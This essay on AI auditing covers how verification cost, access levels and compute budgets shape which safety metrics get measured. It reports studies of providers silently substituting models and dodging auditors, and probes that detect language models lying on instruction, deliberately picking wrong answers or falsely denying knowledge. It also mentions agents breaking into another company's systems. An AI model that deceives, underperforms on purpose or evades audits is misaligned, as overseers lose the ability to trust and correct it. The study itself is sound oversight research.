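# How the cost of verification decides which AI safety metrics get measured

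## What an audit tries to measure and what checking costs

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against criteria that the auditor chooses beforehand. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. Government agencies, hired firms, academics and journalists conduct audits, and some developers audit themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists seven laws and bills that require such audits, including the EU's AI Act and a New York City law on hiring software. The property that matters most is often slow, expensive or legally awkward to observe. Auditors then measure something easier, and anyone who relies on the audit has to judge how well the easier measurement stands in for the harder one.

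Researchers have measured both for medical advice. Developers and researchers commonly grade chatbots on questions from medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) also reports a harder test, in which people used the models themselves. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Given the full text of a scenario, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 people in the UK worked through the same scenarios, some with one of these models and some with whatever they would normally use at home. Those with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one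 were 1.76 times higher in the other group.

The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out facts that the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. An exam question avoids both problems because it supplies all the facts and ends with the model's reply. Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper stand-ins for the human test. Accuracy on 236 exam questions about the same conditions was largely uncorrelated with the results that people got, and scores above 80% sometimes went with human results below 20%. A second language model playing the patient did better than real people, and its results correlated only weakly with theirs. The three chatbots date from 2024, and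 newer ones may be better at drawing facts out of a user, so the size of the gap may have changed, but exams still don't test what users tell the model or what they take from its reply.

The *target property* is what the auditor wants to know, in this case whether people who consult a chatbot work out what may be wrong with them. A *proxy metric* is what the auditor measures instead because it is cheaper or easier to check, such as the model's accuracy when it works alone. The *bias* of the metric is the systematic difference between the two. More data does not remove this bias, so another million exam questions would have made the figure for exam accuracy more precise without improving the estimate for patients.

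*Verification cost* means everything a trustworthy measurement requires: computing, expert time, access to the system, disclosure of secrets and calendar time. Money can be the smaller part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) observed 153 novices in a physical laboratory for eight weeks to learn whether AI helped them with difficult biological procedures. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that took part in the study, the trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading sets of biology questions cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The trial also occupied four people for more than a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. METR says the main barrier to more trials is finding skilled staff, especially people who can run such an operation.

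Audits can also require access to sensitive information. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared auditing in nine industries and scored each on factors including how costly its claims are to verify and how much harm a leak of the necessary information could do. Where such factors were high, public agencies tended to do more of the auditing themselves, putting independence ahead of efficiency. Nine cases can show only a loose association, but the trade-off is also familiar in AI auditing.

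### Levels of access

An auditor's access to a system limits which tests are possible. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Tests that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs, nothing more | Question sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that use only the outputs |
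| Grey-box | See some internal values as well, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | See all internal values, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and train the model further | Attacks computed from the model's internals, study of its internal mechanisms, further training to expose dormant abilities |
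| Outside-the-box | See training data, code, logs and documents, and question staff | Checks of the data and methods, tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own testing |

The first three rows are successive levels of access to the model. Outside-the-box access is independent of them, so an auditor may read every internal document without ever having access to the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Developers tend to refuse both inspection and copying, and this arrangement allows inspection without copying.

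*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds time to the list. White-box access for three days may be worth less than black-box access for a month. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The paper tries to fill this gap with a scheme of three levels that pairs deeper access with fuller information.

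Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Training data or code alone cannot establish how the finished model behaves, they say, because the same data can yield many different models. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The two claims are compatible, and Cen and Alur themselves say that black-box tests have blind spots, such as the developer's intentions. The disagreement is over how much more access to require. Cen and Alur think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, partly because no standard procedure could account for every system's peculiarities. Experiments that measure what auditors learn from extra access bear directly on this disagreement, and they belong with the audits of deployed models.

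*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats model access, data and computing as resources that an auditor can partly trade for one another, and proposes measuring the "exchange rate" between them. If a company refuses access to its model, a regulator could then ask for more data or computing instead.

### What developers and auditors protect

Developers have sound reasons to limit auditors' access. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. Even grey-box access can leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. Auditors who test without the usual safeguards learn how to get past them, and those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Supervising auditors also takes up staff time in the weeks when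 a company is trying to release a model. Users' conversations may be the best evidence of how a system behaves, but they are private. The law protects some of these interests. Under California's privacy act, as Cen and Alur point out, risk assessments do not oblige a business to divulge trade secrets, and European data protection law limits regulators to what is necessary and proportionate.

Auditors need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who knows them can adjust the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues raise this danger for black-box tests in particular. But a black-box test normally sends its questions to the developer's own servers, so running a secret test may be enough to expose it. Giving the auditor the model's weights would keep the questions secret but put the weights at risk. Special hardware and cryptography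 can partly solve this problem, but they limit what auditors can test.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that other industries have solved most of the confidentiality problem, since companies routinely show confidential records to financial auditors and prospective buyers under strict terms. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company chooses to supply. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception, but they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

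Auditors and the firms they audit sometimes have the same interests, which can be worse than a conflict. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) observes that both may gain from the appearance of rigour. A firm wants a clean report, and an auditor wants to be hired again. A cheap test that nobody expects the firm to fail suits them both, and the cost of a better test is then more an excuse for using the cheap one than the reason for it.

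### Five ways to make a measurement cheaper

Running fewer samples is the least harmful way to reduce the work of an audit. It widens the margin of error without adding bias, and readers can see the extra uncertainty in the report's error bars. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has released a tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. But small samples can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 conversations, an auditor who samples 1,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

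Weaker elicitation does more damage. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. An auditor who does too little of it will tend to underestimate the model's ability, and this bias predictably makes a dangerous model look safer than it is, even when the size of the bias is hard to predict. Sometimes the auditor can't avoid this, because outsiders who can test only the public version of a model face safety filters that hide its upper limits, as Charnock and colleagues explain. Query caps may also leave them with too few answers for a statistically significant result.

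In the medical example, a fixed set of questions replaced an interactive task to save resources, and the same substitution is made in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based questions from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. Because the two studies set different tasks, the gap between their results does not measure the bias of the question sets. The results do show that AI can help novices substantially with computer-based questions without detectably helping them in the laboratory.

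An auditor may also test a different copy of the model. It might be a checkpoint, which is a version saved during training, or a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Often it is the version available to programmers through an application programming interface (API), while the public uses a chat website with its own settings and features. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that automated testing of chat websites needs extra engineering to keep data collection stable. It warns that researchers will therefore accept the API as a good enough proxy, whatever people actually use.

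Evaluations also use old models as substitutes for current ones. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) surveyed 11,628 medical papers and found that the median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. The paper attributes this difference to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials, because 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, and among papers on families still in development the lag hardly differed by type of study. Only 22 trials tested families still in development, so some effect of trial length may remain. Even a prompt audit can become outdated, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks.

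The most drastic way to make checking easier is to measure a different property. New York City's law requires an annual "bias audit" of automated hiring tools. The city's rules, which Cen and Alur examine in detail, specify a short list of statistics, mainly selection rates (the share of each group that the tool picks) and impact ratios (which compare those rates). If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Anyone with the records can compute that in an afternoon. The ratio does not show whether the tool turned away qualified women, and a tool with equal rates may still treat similar applicants differently. The rules also forbid auditors to infer a missing race or sex, so the corresponding calculation leaves out applicants who did not state theirs.

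Real evaluations combine these shortcuts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether its model Beam would help a novice plan a biological attack. A small number of participants wrote plans on paper, with no laboratory work, and assessors scored the plans against a list of 14 indicators. The participants used a pre-launch checkpoint, which the study compared with another model, Kimi K3, so the result measures added risk relative to Kimi K3, not total risk. Reflection states most of these limits, including that the result is not statistically significant. The statistics reveal the small sample but not the effect of leaving out laboratory work.

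### A simple model of bias and budget

A short calculation shows when a cheap, biased measurement beats a costly, valid one. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no real audit. Suppose an auditor with a budget of B dollars wants to estimate a rate, such as the share of users who receive harmful advice. One valid measurement costs c dollars, so the budget buys B/c of them. If a single measurement has variance s², the average of all of them has variance s² divided by B/c. The valid metric has no bias, so that is its entire mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth):

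Valid metric: error = s²c/B

The cheap metric costs c′ per measurement and has bias b. Assume for simplicity that its variance is also s². Its mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance:

Cheap metric: error = b² + s²c′/B

A larger budget shrinks s²c/B and s²c′/B towards zero but does not change b². The cheap metric is more accurate until the budget reaches s²(c − c′)/b², where the two errors are equal. Beyond that, the valid metric is more accurate.

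With s² = 0.25 (the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have), c = $1,000, c′ = $1 and b = 0.2, the break-even budget is 0.25 × 999 / 0.04, or about $6,244. The table gives the square root of each mean squared error, which is on the same scale as the rate.

| Budget | True error, valid metric | True error, cheap metric | Standard error reported for the cheap metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
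| $6,244 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| $25,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| $100,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

With $2,000, the auditor can afford two valid measurements or 2,000 cheap ones, and should choose the cheap ones. The report will still mislead, because its standard error is about 0.011 while the true error is about 0.2, some eighteen times larger. Spending more on the cheap metric makes this worse, because it shrinks the standard error without improving accuracy.

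The break-even point is very sensitive to the bias, b. If b is halved to 0.1, the break-even point rises to about $25,000, so an auditor with a modest budget would do well to keep using the proxy. If b is 0.6, roughly the gap between chatbots alone and chatbots with users in the medical study, the break-even point falls to $694, less than the price of one valid measurement. With a bias that large, observing a single real user would on average give a more accurate estimate than any number of cheap proxy tests.

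The bias b, the difference between the proxy and the target property, is the only quantity in the formula that the auditor cannot look up. Estimating it requires measuring the target property at least some of the time, and the auditor chose a proxy to avoid that expense. A budget of $2,000 buys only two valid measurements, which reveal almost nothing about b. With somewhat more money, the auditor could use a small sample of valid measurements to correct a large sample of proxy measurements. Without it, the auditor has to guess each metric's bias when choosing between them, and cannot use the proxy results to check the guess.

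The model favours the costly metric by assuming that it has no bias, but the laboratory trial shows how far a real one can fall short. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few novices finished the tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Many participants may also have used the AI poorly; 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image for it to examine. The result has also aged, and an expensive trial of last year's models may now be a worse guide to current ones than a cheap test run this week. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and finds that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, including consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The UK government, summarising its own institute's testing, had already reported that AI was helping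 non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them.

### Why auditors use cheap metrics

The main attraction of black-box tests is that they are easy to repeat. Once someone has written a question set, anyone can run it in the same way on each new model, whereas a trial with human participants needs people every time. Cen and Alur add that a black-box test need not change when a developer redesigns the model's internals, so one procedure can work for many systems, and that it does not always require much technical skill. They also call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That seems too strong, because it holds only if the copy tested is the one people use and the developer has not tuned it to the test.

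The cost of an audit also decides who can do one. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* points out that poorer researchers and communities already can't afford large-scale testing through programming interfaces. A rule that accepted only laboratory trials or white-box inspection would leave the work to a few rich organisations, some of which depend on the developers for permission and fees. Twenty rough audits by independent groups could well uncover more than one thorough audit by a contractor, though all twenty would share any bias in their common metric.

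Bias in a proxy may not matter for comparing models. If the proxy overstates two models' scores by the same 0.2, the difference between them is still correct. But equal bias is a demanding condition, and the medical study gives reason not to assume it, because exam scores there were largely uncorrelated with what people achieved.

Developers have also used inexpensive tests to rule out risks. A model that cannot answer written questions about a laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through it, so a low score is evidence against the risk. According to METR, companies could rely on this until recently because models did worse than experts on biology questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and models have since passed the experts on most such tests. The laboratory trial showed that a high score is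 not comparably strong evidence of danger. The written tests are still run on every new model, but they can no longer rule out the risk for models that score well.

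## Auditing a deployed model from its outputs alone

Most outsiders who audit an AI model can only send inputs and read the outputs, as a customer would. Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that voluntary external audits of leading models had mainly worked this way. This black-box access is enough to measure properties of the outputs themselves, such as how often a model answers correctly or refuses, or whether it rates two groups of applicants differently. Auditors can also write inputs for situations that have not yet arisen.

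Other properties go unmeasured when the auditor sees only outputs. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it). The auditor also can't separate a model from the filters around it. If a filter blocks a dangerous answer, the product looks safe, but the auditor doesn't learn what the model would do if someone got past the filter.

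Outputs also reveal little about why a company built a system as it did. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts. The company's own data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who read the ranking formula could have questioned the weighting years earlier, while one who saw only people's feeds might have noticed more angry posts without finding the cause.

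Cen and Alur nevertheless start from outputs, partly because they consider software easier to audit this way than human recruiters. To audit an employer's hiring staff, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved, give them sample applications and watch them decide, and staff could easily hide their real preferences. Software can answer the same questions thousands of times, and Cen and Alur think its answers reflect how it would behave in practice. Companies have used similar reasoning to resist giving more access. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

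Auditing a model differs from auditing recruiters because the company that runs the software can recognise an auditor and send the questions to a different model, or change the model a week after the audit. Researchers have developed tests to check whether the auditor and the public get the same model.

### Silent changes and substitutes

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. The decline at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) says that the faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), declared the problem resolved on 17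 September. Willison's post *Anthropic* quotes the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. An audit that was correct in July could still have been wrong about some of the answers the models gave in August.

Some providers also have a motive to change models on purpose. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A provider that bills for a model with 405 billion parameters (weights) but runs one with 70 billion, or a quantised copy, saves on hardware. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether customers could tell, and most methods failed:

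- They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantised copy. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, although the same kind of classifier can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.
- They asked models to identify themselves. The models gave at best a family name and a developer, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually worked.
- They compared benchmark scores. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantised copy 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions the quantised copy scored higher.
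- They turned off random sampling and compared commercial services' answers with those of local copies of two models. Over 100 questions the outputs never matched exactly, so a mismatch is no evidence of cheating.

When a model and its copy have nearly equal benchmark scores, substituting the copy adds little bias to an audit of average accuracy. The scores don't show whether the copy's safeguards still work or whether it treats groups in the same way.

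A provider can make detection harder still by using the substitute for only some requests. Cai and colleagues examined a statistical test that compares the distributions of replies from two sources. When one reply in five came from the quantised copy, the test detected the substitution about as rarely as it raised false alarms. The Claude faults affected less than a fifth of requests at their peak, though a faulty answer may differ more from a normal one than a quantised copy's answer does. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and answer those with the real model.

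### Cheaper tests for changes

Before a language model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these log-probabilities to detect changes. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token in return, and repeats this several times in each of two periods. It averages each candidate token's log-probability within each period, then averages the absolute differences between the periods over all the candidates. Because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, the test also shuffles the answers between the two periods many times. If the shuffled sets rarely differ as much as the real ones, the model or the equipment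 that runs it has probably changed.

The comparison with older methods used 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, made by training them further, removing weights or adding noise. The table gives each method's AUROC, which measures how well it separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The costs are for hourly testing at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | What it compares | AUROC | Cost per year |
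|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Even small costs matter when a test has to run continuously. An earlier volunteer-scale project ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

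The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same, and none affected the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. The researchers asked four companies about some of the suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

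A shift in log-probabilities is a proxy metric for what the auditor wants to know, which is whether the model behaves differently in ways that matter. New hardware or software can also trigger the test. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial difference in text encoding. Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using the test as an alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. The test is also unavailable on most services, because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

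Where an interface returns only text, an auditor can look for inputs on which the model is undecided. A model gives each candidate token a score z, and the odds between two candidates are

odds = e^((z₁ − z₂)/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose that two tokens are tied and a small change to the model raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the split moves from 50–50 to about 51–49, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds become about 148 to 1, and a handful of samples shows that one answer has almost vanished.

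Chauvin and colleagues (2026) call such prompts border inputs. They find them by sending short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Rounding and other irregularities make exact ties common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input. On altered copies of nine small models, the test reached an AUROC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The next-best method that uses only text reached 0.61 at the same cost.

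In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched a change in Together AI's public log, where the provider had announced redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who did not read the log might not have known that another model was answering under the old name.

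Both methods detect change over time, so a model that was weaker than advertised from the first day would pass. Detecting such a model requires a trustworthy copy for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's answers with those of an authentic copy that the auditor runs locally. It reports that this detects quantised copies, harmful further training and outright replacement better than earlier methods when queries are limited. The test's queries are also much less conspicuous than an hourly request for a reply to "x", which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the auditor and treat it differently. But outsiders can't obtain an authentic copy of a closed model such as GPT or Claude, so they can only compare its current answers with its past ones.

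### Limits on what auditors can ask

Providers limit how many requests each customer can send, usually to share capacity. Cai and colleagues observe that such limits, together with small budgets, prevent auditors from repeating benchmarks often enough to distinguish similar models. The limits matter less for light monitoring. When Chauvin and colleagues reached a limit, their program waited and tried again at no extra charge.

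Changes to a provider's interface can make a deployed model harder to audit. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, so a one-token test now produces sixteen times as much output. OpenAI's own interface still allowed one token, and nothing suggests that the rule was aimed at auditors. Several large providers also restricted a feature for adjusting token probabilities after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full probabilities. The restrictions protected trade secrets but removed a way to check which model was running.

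The border-input test needs the first token that a model produces. When a model reasons at length before it answers, that token is in the reasoning, which some services hide. The test therefore failed on both versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss that Amazon serves. The survey of 131 endpoints also left out those with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive models.

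### An experiment on access, data and computing

The two papers from 2024 argued about access mostly from principle and earlier research. In November 2026 Sarah Cen and two other researchers measured what an auditor gains from it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes a procedure in which a small neural network, called a probe, does the auditor's work. The researchers vary three resources:

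- Access starts with the model's final output. It then extends to the raw score or probabilities behind that output, and finally to the hidden layers, which are the intermediate results of the model's calculation.
- Data is the number of queries or transcripts available.
- Compute is the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters.

The researchers trained probes for every combination on a grid, 64 times each with different random choices, and scored them on held-out cases. They plotted the results as a surface and drew level curves on it, each joining combinations that give equally good audits. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of the other, and the slope shows how much more is needed. Where a curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

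The published curves show the best of the 64 runs at each point, picked by its test score. A real auditor could not pick a probe this way, so the curves somewhat overstate how well an auditor would do. But a better-designed probe might get more from the same resources.

### Fairness gaps

In the fairness task, the probe estimates the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

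gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding or penalising unequal treatment to produce a wide range of gaps. Each probe received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses.

For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, yes-or-no predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates.

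Larger probes do better partly because of how the probes are designed. A probe's input grows quickly with the number of queries, so the smallest probes had only one or two units per layer to process 100 queries. An auditor with enough queries could find the gap without a neural network, by subtracting one average of outputs from another.

The number of queries is the main constraint on an audit that uses only a model's outputs. If a hiring tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, an auditor needs about 440 answers for each group to estimate the difference of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.03 by simple counting. A strict cap on queries would therefore harm this audit more than a refusal to reveal the model's internals.

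### Manipulated answers

In the manipulation task, the auditor asks for the model's response to one input, and a dishonest developer returns its response to another. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. For each query, they chose a substitute input that was as similar as possible but received the opposite prediction with a similar level of confidence. The probe then had to classify responses as honest or dishonest.

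The probes scored an AUROC of about 0.50 from predictions alone, regardless of data or compute. Averaged over all amounts of both, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. The average with access to every layer was still only about 0.69, though this includes probes trained on a single query per model. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

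Grey-box access can expose a developer who cheats carelessly, but it is much weaker against a careful one. In a separate trial, the researchers ignored confidence and picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction as the substitute. These substitutes tended to be borderline cases with unusually low confidence, so the raw score was enough to detect them almost perfectly.

The setup explains much of the 0.50 result. Each probe judged one response at a time, and a single yes or no from an unfamiliar model is as consistent with fraud as with honesty. The added data consisted of training examples from other models, so the probes never got more answers from the suspected model. A real auditor could use two methods that the experiment did not test: collecting many answers from one developer to look for contradictions, or sending the same questions from an ordinary customer's account to compare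 the replies.

### Lies told by language models

The lie-detection task uses four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a system prompt (instructions that the user does not see) tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model has been told to deceive and answers wrongly a question that it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

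The table shows the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes. Each column includes the access in the columns to its left.

| Transcripts | Reply text | Log-probabilities | One hidden layer | Six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The probes reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. The 0.90 result used log-probabilities as well as text, so it applies to an auditor with grey-box access. With strict black-box access, where the auditor sees only the text, the probes reached 0.86. Nearly all the benefit of the model's internals came from a single layer close to the output, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

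The averages hide differences between models in how well more transcripts make up for less access. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities scored higher (0.88) than 100 transcripts with a hidden layer (0.85), so data could replace access. On Gemma, both scored 0.93. On Qwen, the larger set of transcripts scored only 0.88, compared with 0.98 for the hidden layer. A regulator who based an access rule on the Mistral results would therefore have the wrong rule for Qwen.

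The researchers then tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model deliberately picks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the third, it describes its own character as the opposite of what it normally reports. With all the data and access, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

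Access to hidden layers made some of these lies easier to detect and others harder. For false denials by Qwen, full access raised the AUROC to 0.87, from 0.63 with text alone. For wrong multiple-choice answers by Llama, full access lowered it to 0.49, which is no better than chance, from 0.57 with log-probabilities. Adding training transcripts also lowered the AUROC of probes that used hidden layers, by about 0.02 to 0.03 on average.

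One likely reason is that the hidden layers contain traces of the system prompt. A probe can then score well by detecting the instruction to deceive, but it fails when a model lies without one. On Llama, the AUROC fell least for lies about character, where some system prompts also tell the model to lie. If this explanation is right, an AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies overstates how well a probe can detect lies in ordinary use.

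### From small classifiers to real audits

The experiment suggests that auditors with restricted access can measure fairness gaps well but can barely detect manipulation. Both findings come from very small models. Each classifier takes five numbers as input and has 865 parameters, going by the layer sizes in the paper. By comparison, hiring tools process whole CVs, and large language models have billions of parameters.

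The fairness finding is the easier one to extend, because a difference between average outputs depends only on the outputs, however large the model is. But the experiment gave its auditor two things that real auditors often lack. Its queries came from the same population used to calculate the true gap, whereas a real auditor may have to use invented CVs, which a hiring tool may treat differently from those of real applicants. The auditor also knew each person's group, which privacy rules often prevent. Auditing a chatbot also requires turning free text into a number, which can add bias.

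The manipulation finding is harder to extend in its extreme form, because the AUROC of 0.50 applies to single yes-or-no answers, while a language model's reply can run to hundreds of words. The lie-detection probes did far better than chance from text alone, although detecting lies is a different problem from detecting substituted answers. The tests for changed models can also catch a provider that switches every user to a substitute. But when a provider cheats selectively, Cai and colleagues' results on real language models agree with those on the small classifiers. They found that mixing in some answers from a quantised copy was enough to defeat a statistical test of the text.

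The two findings are also related, because a fairness estimate is only as reliable as the outputs it is based on. A developer could give an auditor falsified answers that hide the gap between groups, and the auditor would then report a precise but wrong figure. Sending some queries from ordinary customer accounts would make this cheating riskier. Running border-input tests at the start and end of an audit, and again later, would show whether the model had changed since the auditor examined it. Both measures are cheap, and neither requires the developer's permission beyond normal use of the service.

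The paper recommends that audit rules specify access, data and computing together for each purpose, rather than access alone. Rules for auditing fairness gaps could allow many queries but no access to internals. An auditor checking for manipulation would want at least the raw scores and some hidden layers, and some assurance that they are genuine. In the experiment, the dishonest developer supplied real internal values, but they came from the substitute input. The researchers argue that many layers of values are harder to fake than a single output, but they did not test a developer who tried to fake them. Some auditors have less access than any level in the experiment. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

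## How limited computing budgets change the measurement

An auditor with complete access to a model still has to pay to run it. Short questions cost little, but agents cost far more because they work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and the auditor pays for the tokens used at each step. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. Evaluating one agent on a set of data-analysis tasks cost $13 on average, while a set of 300 web-browsing tasks cost over $450. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web-browsing test because including it would have cost an estimated $20,000.

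Other benchmarks cost even more. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent tries to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times to get reliable results would cost about $320,000. The leaderboard's figures are approximate. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes three errors in the leaderboard's results. The maintainers reproduced and disclosed all three errors. The paper also points out that a program can count a model call twice and still return a plausible cost.

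Secure hardware makes each run more expensive, and a short testing window limits the number of runs regardless of budget. Auditors therefore economise, and most ways of doing so change what the score measures.

### Part of a benchmark

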